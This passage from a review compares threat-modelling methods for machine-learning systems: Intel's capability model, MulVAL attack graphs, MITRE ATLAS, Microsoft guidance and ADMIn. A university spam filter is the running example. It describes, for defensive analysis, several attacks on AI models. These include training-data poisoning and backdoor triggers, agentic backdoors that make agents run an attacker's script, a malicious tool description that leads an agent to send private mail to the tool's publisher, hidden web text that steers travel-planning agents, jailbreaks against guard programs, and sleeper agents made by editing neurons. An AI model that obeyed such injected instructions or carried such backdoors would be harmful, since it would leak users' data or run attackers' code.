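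Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues keep assets as the starting point but replace STRIDE's six categories with nine capabilities. A capability is the degree to which an adversary can read, change, add to or withhold an asset.

### Nine capabilities

Four of the capabilities concern reading, four concern writing, and one concerns withholding:

| Capability | What the adversary can do | Example at the university |
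|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An intruder copies the archive |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | An administrator opens one department's messages |
| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from its effects | A spammer learns about the weights from the filter's verdicts |
| Monitor | Watch activity around it | An outsider notices when the staff retrain the filter |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part in any way | An intruder overwrites the weights |
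| Make limited changes | Alter only part of it, or only in certain ways | An employee flips a few labels but has to get past spot checks |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through another asset | A spammer shifts the weights by shaping the training data |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | A stranger sends a message that ends up in the archive |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | An attacker deletes the archive |

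A strong capability usually brings weaker ones with it. The Intel researchers set out these implications:

| Capability | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Everything except monitoring |
| Make limited changes | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| Inspect | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Indirectly inspect |
| Influence | Indirectly inspect |
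| Contribute | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the adversary's own data only |
| Indirectly inspect, monitor, withhold | Nothing |

Even someone who can rewrite an asset can't necessarily monitor it, presumably because access to a file doesn't let them see when others use it.

Some of the implications don't always hold. For example, if the university encrypted its archive, an intruder could overwrite it without being able to read it. The rules are deliberately cautious, so that an analyst has to rule a capability out instead of remembering to add it. This causes some false alarms.

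An adversary can also use a weak capability to gain a stronger one. In model fingerprinting, the attacker indirectly inspects a model by measuring how long it takes to run, then deduces its architecture from the timings. Programmers can prevent this deduction by making the running time independent of the architecture.

### Adding without reading

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the ability to contribute "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". One person's records in a training set can affect the model's answers to everyone, whereas adding a record to an ordinary database rarely changes how the software handles other people's records.

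This capability also avoids the problem that authorized users pose for Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity. A capability describes what people can do, whether or not they are allowed to do it, so it applies to the spammers who misled Gmail, since they could contribute to the training data.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that penetration testers document an adversary's "influence capabilities", such as uploading documents, editing comments on support tickets or giving feedback, as carefully as they document network access. It also assigns these capabilities to particular adversaries. For example, a member of the public may be able to upload a file, while a supplier may be able to alter a dataset.

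The boundary between contributing and making limited changes is unclear. In one Intel example, an adversary fully controls the descriptions of a language model's tools but can't see the user's request. The software joins the descriptions and the request into one prompt, and the researchers classify the adversary's control over the whole prompt as "contribute". Elsewhere they write that full control over some of the raw data amounts to "limited changes" to the dataset. These situations look alike because the adversary fully controls one component in both.

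The choice matters because "limited changes" is the stronger capability and makes more attacks possible. One workable rule is to use "contribute" when people can only add their own items, and "limited changes" when they can alter items that somebody else supplied.

### How control passes between assets

An adversary usually has less control over a whole asset than over one of its components. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a dataset with two sources, one trustworthy and one that the adversary controls. Labelers see the data, so the adversary has to keep any alterations inconspicuous. Because the adversary can make only limited changes to one source and can't see the other, it can only contribute to the combined dataset.

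Control also passes from one asset to another along dependency chains. A model's outputs depend on its inputs and weights. The weights depend on the training data and validation results, which engineers use to decide what to change. Hyper-parameters depend on validation and monitoring results, and monitoring results depend on inputs and outputs.

For a spammer at the university, the chain looks like this:

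1. **The spammer's own messages:** arbitrary changes.
2. **The archive:** contribute, because some of those messages end up in it.
3. **The weights:** influence, because the training program calculates them from the archive.
4. **Verdicts on other people's mail:** influence, because they depend on the weights.

The ability to read assets passes in the opposite direction, so anyone who can query the filter can indirectly inspect its weights and, through them, the training data.

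The chains reveal some less obvious routes of attack. A program that checks a dataset for errors needs to read it but not write to it, so an intruder who takes over the program may be unable to change the data. But the intruder could falsify the results of the check, and staff might then throw out good data or keep bad data. The researchers call this gaining influence over the dataset.

An attacker can also tamper with training data without changing the stored dataset. Some training programs alter each example just before using it, for instance by cropping an image, and then discard the altered version. If an attacker corrupted the library that does this, the model would learn from poisoned examples, but checking the stored dataset afterwards would not reveal the attack because that copy would still be clean.

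A weak capability can still cause a lot of harm. "Influence" covers anything from a tiny shift in the weights to a reliable backdoor, and "contribute" covers one message as well as ten thousand. Whether an attack works can depend on the number of items, as it did in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. An analyst should therefore record how much somebody can contribute. The Intel method has room for such constraints but no standard way to express them.

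### Matching capabilities to attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. **Record capabilities.** For each stage of the project, list the assets and the capabilities that known vulnerabilities could give an adversary over them. The researchers call the result the adversary footprint.
2. **Add assumptions about outside assets.** For a downloaded model or dataset, write down what somebody might have done to it before it arrived, and why.
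3. **Break down known attacks.** For each attack, list the assets the attacker must affect and the weakest capability that would be enough for each.
4. **Compare.** An attack is in scope if the footprint meets all its requirements.
5. **Choose defences.**

Let *R* be an attack's requirements and *AF* the footprint, both written as sets of pairs of an asset and a capability. The attack is in scope if, for every pair (*a*, *r*) in *R*, there is a pair (*a*, *c*) in *AF* such that *c* is the same as *r* or implies it. Implications work in one direction only. For example, the ability to make limited changes implies the ability to contribute, but not the reverse.

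The procedure lets specialists work separately. For example, a hardware engineer might find that disturbing a chip's power supply briefly changes a running model's weights. The engineer can record "temporary changes to weights during inference" without needing to know which attacks this permits, because the comparison will show that evasion is one of them. Product teams can also reuse the list of attacks.

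In the second step, the analyst may rely on records of how an asset was made, its producer's reputation, or how much scrutiny the asset has received. Without some justification like this, the analyst would have to assume that someone had gained full control over every downloaded file.

The published algorithm pools capabilities without recording who holds them. Suppose only staff can add training data to a plagiarism detector, and only students submit essays to it. A backdoor needs both capabilities, so the algorithm would count it as in scope, even though a staff member and a student would have to conspire. The researchers tell analysts to distinguish between adversaries, but the pseudocode stores only assets and capabilities. Running the comparison separately for each adversary and each plausible alliance would solve the problem.

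Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have written software for the comparison. They were still building the list of attacks when they published the method in 2025.

### A worked example: backdoors

Their main example is a filter that blocks unacceptable images in advertisements, for instance those promoting racism. The attacker wants the filter to approve any image that contains a faint pattern, and could get the pattern into the training data in four ways:

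| Method | Capability over training data |
|---|---|
| Add the pattern to harmless images in a public dataset | Limited changes, because somebody may look at them |
| Alter images during collection or in storage | Limited changes, for the same reason |
| Corrupt the library that alters images just before training | Arbitrary changes, because nobody reviews the results |
| Submit harmless-looking images to the system that collects training data | Contribute |

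The last method needs the weakest capability and no break-in, so the researchers list "contribute" as the requirement for the training dataset. The attacker must also add the pattern to the advertisements, which requires "limited changes" to the model's inputs. An attacker who can't afford advertising space can't use the backdoor.

The university can make the same comparison for its spam filter. Anyone with an email address can contribute messages to the archive, and spammers have complete control over the messages they send. This meets both requirements, so the attack is in scope. A spammer could plant a trigger phrase by putting it in harmless messages and waiting for users to leave them in their inboxes. The comparison shows only that the spammer can reach the necessary assets, not that the filter would learn the phrase.

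The university could defend itself by screening the training data, or by leaving the backdoor in place and checking the filter's outputs against a second model's. The Intel researchers suggest the second approach as an alternative to expensive retraining.

The requirement concerning inputs is too strict. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The imagined attacker could only add documents to the web text, up to 0.1% of the total, so all later training was clean. The documents taught the models to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared.

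One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type in the course of ordinary work. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once:

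| Model size (parameters) | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

A single attempt would succeed less often, but an agent in daily use makes many attempts. These figures are for documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were mostly less effective. On tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

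When the trigger is an ordinary file path, the victim supplies it, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the model's inputs. If a company kept outsiders away from its agent's inputs, the Intel algorithm would wrongly rule out backdoors. The list of attacks needs another entry for backdoors with naturally occurring triggers, which require only the ability to contribute to the training data. The narrower attack on SpamBayes also fits this pattern, since legitimate senders wrote the messages that the filter kept from the victim.

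The experiment also shows that control does not always weaken along the chain. The attacker starts with one of the weakest capabilities and ends up running programs on somebody else's computer. Because the attacker controls the website, they can change the script even after the model is in use.

Popularity is also a poor reason to trust a downloaded model, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Thousands of satisfied users might never notice a backdoor.

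### The Enterprise RAG case study

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for a company chatbot. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements a language model's prompt with data from a retrieval store.

The system takes in documents, emails, chat messages and technical databases. An embedding model converts the text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which the system stores in a vector database. When an employee asks a question, the request passes through a login system and a gateway. The system then retrieves passages, ranks them and sends them to the language model with the question. Guard programs check for unsafe content before the system builds the prompt and again after the model answers.

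The researchers divide the assets into four zones:

| Zone | Capabilities listed | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|
| Company data | Read, write | Access controls, data validation, integrity checks |
| Data processing | Read, write, contribute | Checks on embeddings, detection of anomalies |
| Language model processing | Read, execute | Cleaning inputs, filtering outputs, separating contexts |
| Monitoring | Read, write | Unalterable logs, real-time monitoring |

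Apart from "contribute", these are the conventional terms that the nine capabilities were supposed to refine. An analyst can't tell whether "write" means arbitrary changes, limited changes or influence. "Execute", which the researchers use for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), isn't one of the nine capabilities.

The case study could also have used dependency chains. Emails are part of the company data, so any outsider who writes to an employee may be able to contribute to that zone, yet the table lists only reading and writing there. The outsider's text could pass from the email into the vector database, then into a prompt, and so influence the answer to a colleague's question. The researchers' diagram marks data poisoning and prompt injection as possible attacks, but they don't trace this route.

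They break down one attack, jailbreaking, into three requirements. The attacker must be able to write specially worded queries, get past the guard program, and receive the unfiltered answer. The last two nearly describe a successful jailbreak, so matching them to the system does little to explain how the attack might happen. Requirements about what the attacker can learn about the guard, or how many queries the system allows, would be more useful.

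The researchers conclude that clever wording might get past the guard and that the company should concentrate its defences there, but they don't report trying such an attack. They also don't list which attacks their algorithm found to be in or out of scope, or compare their method with another. The case study shows that the method's first step, listing assets and capabilities, is practical for a realistic design, but it doesn't test the nine capabilities or the matching algorithm.

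Their other example, an agent that writes Rust programs, breaks their own rule about minimum capabilities. It involves a dependency confusion attack, in which the attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of a company's private packages and hopes the company's software will download it instead. The researchers require write access to the file that lists the project's packages. But in their description the attacker only writes a prompt and the agent edits the file, so "influence" would be enough. An analyst who looked only for people with write access might conclude that the project was safe.

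### Attack graphs

The Intel algorithm compares a list of capabilities with a list of requirements, but it doesn't work out how an attacker would get from one computer to the next. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) had already approached this problem in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* with attack graphs, diagrams that show how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to reach a goal.

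They also begin with assets, 15 in all, including the data store, the labelling process and the service that delivers predictions. They then define 11 kinds of access, separately from what the attacker knows. An attacker may know which public model a company uses, for instance, without having access to the company's copy. They consider three STRIDE threats as the attacker's goals: tampering, denial of service and information disclosure.

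To draw the graphs, they extended MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005. The user describes a system as a set of facts, such as "the web server can connect to the database". Rules define what follows from combinations of facts. For example, a simplified rule might be that anyone who can read files on a computer that stores the model file has read access to the model. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly, and each conclusion can serve as a condition in another rule.

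Their rule for one kind of evasion has five conditions, including that the attacker can query the model and knows what task it performs. A rule for poisoning has ten. One is that the company retrains the model continuously, because poisoned data has no effect if nobody trains on it. The Intel requirements for a backdoor omit this condition.

Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on an imaginary company with a web server, a prediction service and a feature store, which is a database of processed training data. The company retrains its model every hour. MulVAL found two ways for an attacker to make the model misclassify an input:

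- **Evasion:** The attacker poses as a customer, sends queries to the prediction service and adjusts the input until the model gets it wrong.
- **Poisoning:** The attacker breaks into the web server through a known flaw. A firewall allows the web server to contact the feature store, so the attacker exploits a second flaw there and alters the training data. After the next retraining, the attacker sends the input that the model now misclassifies.

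In the poisoning route, the graph connects the model to a flaw in the web server that has nothing to do with machine learning. An analyst working only from a list of capabilities might never have made that connection.

The researchers calculate the risk of each route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps and then multiplying by a score for impact. The last row below applies their figures to a case they didn't consider, in which the attacker can contribute training data without breaking in, as spammers can at the university:

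| Route | Probability | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning through the web server | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Poisoning by contributing data | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

The company should therefore deal with evasion first, but the university should perhaps worry more about poisoning. Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts to compare the features that make attacks more or less severe. The resulting scores for poisoning were fairly low, between 5.6 and 6.8, whereas stealing a model through queries scored 8.0. The researchers explain that poisoning requires write access to the training set, which is a reasonable assumption for a closed database but not for a system that learns from the public.

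The risk figures are sensitive to how impact and probability are calculated. The demonstration uses a targeted poisoning attack, which the paper elsewhere counts only as tampering, but the calculation adds denial of service, which doubles the impact. Without denial of service, the two poisoning risks would be 0.05 and 0.12, and evasion would rank first in both cases. The printed formula also assigns the highest probability to the attacks that perform worst, the opposite of what the researchers do in the demonstration. Applied as printed, it would raise the risk of poisoning through the web server to 0.20, the same as evasion.

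A graph can contain only steps that someone has written a rule for, so if MulVAL finds no route to an asset, a rule may simply be missing. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found 38 papers that extended MulVAL, but their combined rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The survey concludes that MulVAL isn't yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

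*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) has since extended MulVAL to groups of language-model agents. It tests a travel planner in which one agent interprets the request, another searches the web and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds to the request an instruction to prefer a certain blog, where hidden text recommends a dangerous place as a restaurant. The second agent reads the blog, and the third sends the traveller to the dangerous place.

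Gandhi and colleagues carried out this attack on a working application, which neither the Intel researchers nor Bitton and colleagues did. But before generating the graph, they wrote rules for this type of attack, including one for each of its three steps. So the exercise shows that MulVAL can represent the attack, but not that it would have discovered it.

Even a graph with accurate rules doesn't prove that an attacker could complete a whole route. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, examines a scenario in which many agents carry a hidden instruction, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy data and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, often with high success rates, but Matsuoka found no public record of the complete sequence up to August 2026. He warns against treating evidence for the steps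 as evidence for the sequence.

Matsuoka uses the graph mainly to find combinations of defences that block every route. At Bitton and colleagues' hypothetical company, fixing the web server would block the poisoning route but leave evasion open. Limiting customers' queries might hinder evasion, but an attacker who had poisoned the model would need only a few queries.

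## What starting from assets adds over starting from attacks

Attack graphs and the Intel algorithm both start from assets, but they can find only attacks already written down as a rule or a list of requirements. That limit is a possible reason to start from a catalogue of attacks instead, though this approach has drawn two objections. Mauri and Damiani object that most existing methods document what attackers have done and provide only a static taxonomy. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues complain that such methods make a team go through its product again for every new attack. How far these objections hold depends on what the alternatives offer.

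### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps. Each step belongs to a tactic, which is the attacker's goal, and uses a technique, which is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 of the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, such as stealing passwords or moving from one computer to another, correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer systems. The other two, which are specific to AI, are getting some form of access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training an imitation.

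A spammer's attempt to get past the university's filter might look like this:

1. **Reconnaissance:** read papers and blog posts by the staff who built the filter.
2. **Resource development:** download a public collection of spam and a similar model.
3. **AI attack staging:** adapt that model into an imitation of the filter and look for wording that fools it.
4. **Defense evasion:** send messages with that wording to the university.

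The analyst checks whether the university's system would make each step of the attack possible. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope.

MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI, so the university could skip those meant only for agents. A second label gives the strength of the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. These levels don't measure difficulty, so reading conference papers about a target is labeled only "feasible" even though anyone can do it.

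STRIDE-AI has no equivalent of these evidence labels. Its tables list known attacks without distinguishing laboratory results from real incidents, so a team with little time can't tell which attacks criminals already use.

Describing attacks as sequences also helps with choosing defences. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. It matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequences and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks.

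A written attack sequence can also serve as a test script. MITRE (2026) describes work on playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows them. An entry such as "labelled data: tampering" would need much more work before anyone could test it.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS because it has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

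### Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft released two documents in 2019 that combined STRIDE with a list of ways machine learning can fail. One adapted the company's threat modelling process to AI. The other was a taxonomy of 11 attacks and 6 unintentional failures. The attacks range from making small changes to a model's input to exploiting flaws in the software libraries it uses. Microsoft also published a bug bar for ranking the severity of deliberate attacks.

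Adam Shostack reviewed the two documents in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He liked having attacks and accidents in one framework, and combining very general questions, such as how a product could harm customers, with very specific attacks. But three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, and he found very little about bias.

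Shostack's most useful criticism concerns an attack that adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. According to Microsoft's taxonomy, this requires no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because an attacker who obtained and altered an image would still need permission to write it back to the hospital's image store. An attack description can be correct in general but wrong about a particular system, and a diagram or a list of assets makes such mistakes easier to spot.

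Microsoft has since moved closer to the asset-centric approach. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* includes a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks". The assets it names include private data, the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions, user safety, and users' trust in the system. The company's current guidance page also begins by identifying what needs protection.

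Some of these assets would be hard to use with STRIDE, because nobody can copy a user's trust or flood it with requests. Trust and safety suffer when an attack on something else succeeds, so they are more useful for judging how bad a threat is than for finding it. The Microsoft article lists three things to do first, starting with mapping where untrusted data enters the system, which is closer to drawing a data flow diagram than to listing assets.

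### Diagrams combined with attack libraries

A third approach combines traditional threat modelling, based on data flow diagrams, with libraries of known attacks on machine learning. Wilhjelm and Younis proposed it in 2020 in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation in Machine Learning Based Systems*. As Mauri and Damiani describe it, the method is meant for the requirements phase, before a team builds the system, and it ranks threats with a bug bar.

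This division of labour makes sense because the diagram shows where data enters and who controls each part, while the library supplies attacks that a security analyst may not know. At the university, a diagram would show messages and button presses arriving from outside, and the library would describe how somebody could use them to poison the filter. If the staff started at the requirements stage, they could still decide not to train on users' reports.

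The drawback is that a model's internal details may be missing from the diagram. A circle labelled "training program" can hide the hyper-parameters, the validation data and the learning algorithm, which STRIDE-AI lists separately.

With these alternatives available, the case for starting from assets depends on four premises:

1. Assets change more slowly than attacks.
2. Asking about every kind of threat to every asset can reveal threats that nobody has published.
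3. A team can reuse its analysis when new attacks appear.
4. Assets have owners and security controls, so the results are easier to act on.

### Do assets change more slowly?

ATLAS has grown quickly. The first two rows below come from MITRE and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the third comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. EC-Council's total of 170 techniques appears to include sub-techniques.

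| Version | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| Later count | 16 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

The number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half, which supports the claim that attacks change quickly but undermines the complaint that attack taxonomies are static.

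Asset lists have grown too. Mauri and Damiani's 2022 list has no entry for prompts, retrieval stores, adapters or tool descriptions, and they acknowledge that identifying assets is an ongoing task. Intel's list looks more stable because its eight types are broad. Tool descriptions, for example, could be added as a component of "inputs" without creating a ninth type.

Broad categories of attack are just as stable. ATLAS gained dozens of techniques but only one tactic. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the latest draft of NIST's attack taxonomy, sorts attacks by the learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most new attacks would fit under those headings. So the published lists show only that broad categories change less than detailed ones, not that assets are inherently more stable.

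The premise is more convincing for a single product. The university's assets change mostly when its own staff change something, and the staff can update the list the same day. But they may not hear about a new attack until months after someone invents it, if at all. This advantage disappears for components that a supplier runs, because the supplier may replace a model without telling its customers.

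### Can an asset list reveal unpublished threats?

A catalogue of attacks includes only those that somebody has reported, but an analyst with a list of assets can at least ask what would happen if somebody altered, copied or withheld each one, without knowing how they would do it.

In practice, STRIDE-AI relies heavily on published attacks. Its threat tables have a column for known attacks, and 17 of the 18 assets have at least one entry there. The exception is requirements, for which Mauri and Damiani found legal problems but no direct attacks. To find failure modes, they ask, among other things, what has gone wrong with the asset in the past. The general threat modelling process they follow ends by checking whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable.

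They also don't report any threat that their method revealed before someone else published it. In the solar case, label flipping was already a well-known attack, and the analysis showed that the company's signatures didn't prevent it. Finding a weakness in one system is still valuable, and it's probably fairer to expect that from an asset list than a new type of attack.

Shostack also doubts that analysts using STRIDE would discover perturbation attacks, such as the one on the X-ray, without special training. STRIDE would prompt them to consider whether someone could tamper with the image, but they would probably imagine somebody replacing it or painting in a tumour.

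A simple model shows why the real attack is hard to guess. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. The average size of a weight is 0.01. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.004, about one shade of grey out of 256, lightening it where the weight is positive and darkening it where the weight is negative. Each change moves the total by only 0.00004 on average, but together they move it by 40. That could easily reverse the diagnosis, although a doctor would see no difference.

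The failure analysis that STRIDE-AI adds to STRIDE may not reveal evasion attacks. Analysts would ask how the deployed model could do something unintended, and a natural answer would be "it misclassifies some scans", which doesn't indicate that an attacker can cause the error at will with an invisible change. STRIDE-AI users learn about evasion from the column of known attacks. Shostack left open whether it was better to fit the new attacks into STRIDE or to create a separate model for them.

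For some assets, though, the analyst doesn't need to guess the attack. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes research in which editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, a model with hidden harmful behaviour. Suppose an analyst at the university had written "tampering with the weights" years earlier, without knowing that such a small edit would be enough. A sensible precaution would have been to record a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Checking the hash later would reveal even an edit this small.

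That precaution works because nobody should alter the approved file. It wouldn't help if somebody had edited the model before the university downloaded it. No similar rule exists for the filter's inputs or training messages, because outsiders are supposed to write those. For these assets, the analyst has to know what kinds of harmful contribution are possible, which is hard to do without a catalogue of attacks.

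The sleeper agent research doesn't prove that STRIDE-AI predicts new attacks either. By 2020, researchers had published attacks that flipped individual bits in a network's weights, so the general idea of tampering with weights was already known when Mauri and Damiani wrote their tables.

### Reusing the analysis

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the usual approach "top-down", because the analyst takes one attack and asks how somebody could carry it out against the product. In their "bottom-up" approach, the analyst records what an adversary could do to each asset, then compares that with what many attacks require.

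The Intel method could save analysts a lot of work. Suppose a company has 20 AI products and researchers publish 10 new attacks. If the analysts started from the attacks, they would have to make 200 assessments. With this method, they would break down each attack once, and a program would compare the 10 sets of requirements with the 20 existing records. The company could also reuse its assumptions about suppliers. If two products contained the same downloaded model, analysts would need to work out only once who might have altered it beforehand, although the consequences might differ between the products.

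The asset-centric method still needs a library of attacks that someone keeps up to date. The Intel researchers suggest that existing catalogues such as ATLAS could add the assets and capabilities each attack requires. This would be sensible, since MITRE already collects the attacks, but the method would still depend on the kind of catalogue it was supposed to improve on.

A new attack can also depend on something the team never recorded. For example, if an attack works only on models retrained every hour and the record doesn't include retraining schedules, the analysts would have to check the schedules of all 20 products.

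Reuse also doesn't strictly require starting from assets. A company could keep its data flow diagrams and apply new entries from an attack library to them, as with Wilhjelm and Younis's combination. Keeping facts about the product separate from facts about attacks is what saves work. The Intel method separates them more formally, which makes it easier to automate.

STRIDE-AI offers less reuse. It doesn't break attacks down into requirements, so when a new attack appears, the analyst has to read about it, decide which assets it affects and update the failure modes by hand, though the completed asset list helps.

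### Who can use an asset-centric analysis?

Work is easier to assign from a list of assets than from a list of attack categories such as "defense evasion", which have no owners. The owner of a weights file can encrypt it, restrict access to it and log who opens it. Mauri and Damiani build ownership into their method by having asset owners write the first lists.

They are less specific about the controls. They write that identifying threats is of little use without guidance on how to counter them, but that no control framework designed for machine learning models existed in 2022. A catalogue organised by attacks can also lead to controls, since ATLAS has 35 mitigations, and sometimes that arrangement is better. For example, limiting the number of queries per account makes more sense as a response to model extraction than as a general measure for protecting weights.

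Some problems also have no obvious owner. Microsoft observes that AI systems often fail where components meet and nobody has made control explicit. If a language model follows an instruction hidden in an email, the mail team may consider the email harmless text, while the model team may consider it another team's data.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss raise a different objection in *ADMIn*, a 2024 conference paper from the University of Waikato. They describe STRIDE-AI as the work most closely related to their own, but argue that an asset-centric approach, while useful for developers and vendors, may not be the best one for organisations that only use AI software. They also think that starting from attacks makes it easier to apply the research literature, because one can build a taxonomy directly from published attacks.

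If the university bought its spam filtering from an outside company, it couldn't examine the labelled archive or the validation data, and might not know whether they existed. It would have too little information to answer many of STRIDE-AI's failure mode questions.

#### The ADMIn method

ADMIn stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. It consists of a diagram of how developers build AI software, with ten processes from requirements to monitoring, and a taxonomy of attacks:

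- **Data:** theft of data or of information about it, and poisoning.
- **Model:** poisoning of the model or its code, learning the rules it enforces through repeated queries, and model extraction.
- **Input:** prompt injection, denial of service, evasion, and interception of inputs or outputs.

The analyst takes the standard diagram, removes parts the software doesn't have, adds any that are missing, and marks which attacks apply to each process. Relating the results to STRIDE is an optional fifth step.

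Kumar and colleagues tried the method on two real products, working with the products' developers. One is an app that identifies New Zealand animals and plants from photographs. Its data and code are public, so theft was irrelevant, but the analysis showed that an attacker could poison the app by compromising iNaturalist, the website that supplies its training data. The other product detects potholes and other road problems. Its training data is private and stored in the cloud, so an attacker could steal it, and the developers couldn't be sure they could trust the data they received from customers.

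These results are plausible, but both exercises involved developers, not customers. The diagram covers data preparation, training and tuning, which a customer can't normally see. The method therefore has much the same difficulty as the asset-centric approach the paper criticises, and the paper doesn't compare the two on the same software.

Customers have assets of their own. If the university bought its filtering, it would still have its incoming mail, its users' reports, the verdicts and the passwords for the service. The Intel method's written assumptions about outside assets would cover everything on the supplier's side. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that suppliers could state their guarantees for each asset without opening their systems to inspection. So the objection applies more to an asset analysis that relies on full access to the development process, as STRIDE-AI mostly does,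 than to the Intel version.

Kumar and colleagues' second exercise gives a reason to list assets. They rule out model extraction for the pothole software because it is open source, although they also write that only known clients can use it and that its training data is private. The sentence ruling out extraction is almost identical to the one about the species app, so it may be a copying mistake. If the code is public, the weights might still be secret, and listing code and weights separately would have required somebody to check whether they were.

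### Stolen weights

It is easier to judge how much the starting point matters by looking at a particular threat. Suppose a spammer breaks into a university server and copies the filter's weights. They can then test new messages on their own computer as often as they like, without sending the university any queries.

With the Intel list, the analyst finds this threat almost at once, because "model parameters" is one of the eight asset types and reading the whole asset is one of the first capabilities to consider. The method also distinguishes this theft from model extraction, which reveals the weights only indirectly.

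STRIDE-AI is less consistent, because it lists information disclosure as a threat to model parameters but not to trained models. Its example for parameters is extraction through queries, so a team following it might limit the number of queries and overlook the backup copy of the weights on another server.

An analyst who follows the attack through ATLAS from the beginning reaches the theft late, under collection and exfiltration. But ATLAS then provides details that the asset lists lack. According to MITRE, attackers commonly look for such files in software repositories, container registries (stores of packaged programs), model repositories and object stores (a common type of cloud storage). MITRE also explains that attackers can use parts of a victim's actual model to craft inputs that fool it, which is what the spammer wants to do.

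ADMIn's entry for model extraction includes stealing a model, but it mostly describes working out the parameters from inputs and outputs. The taxonomy has an entry for stealing a whole dataset but none for copying a file of weights, so an analyst who starts from it might not think of an attacker breaking in to copy the weights.

An ordinary data flow diagram would work as well as any of these methods. If it showed the weights file as a data store, Microsoft's standard routine from the 2000s would assign information disclosure to it, even if the analyst knew nothing about machine learning. Listing the parts of the system reveals the threat, and calling them assets adds little in this case.

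### A malicious tool description

The second example is harder. Suppose the university replaces its filter with an agent based on a language model, and somebody installs a free tool that checks whether links are safe. The tool's description contains an instruction to include the user's last ten messages with every request. The agent reads the description as part of its prompt, follows the instruction and sends private mail to the tool's publisher.

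STRIDE-AI's tables don't cover this attack because they have no entry for prompts or tool descriptions. Adding a row for tool descriptions wouldn't fully solve the problem. The description comes from the publisher and no outsider has altered it, so it meets Mauri and Damiani's definitions of authenticity and integrity. The analyst would still have to notice that an authorized party can be the attacker. Relating the attack to elevation of privilege, as Kumar and colleagues do with prompt injection in general, would help, because the publisher gains access to mail it was not supposed to see.

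A data flow diagram has a similar weakness. If the analyst remembered to include the description, it would appear as data flowing in from an outside party. Microsoft's standard routine would then prompt the analyst to consider someone altering the description in transit or impersonating the publisher, but not a genuine publisher with bad intentions.

The Intel list covers the example well. It includes tool descriptions as a component of inputs, and its capabilities don't depend on permission, so it applies even though the publisher is authorized. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use almost the same attack as an example of the ability to contribute.

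But they cite an exploit of this kind published in May 2025. The example therefore shows that an asset list can accommodate a known attack, not that the list would have led anyone to discover it.

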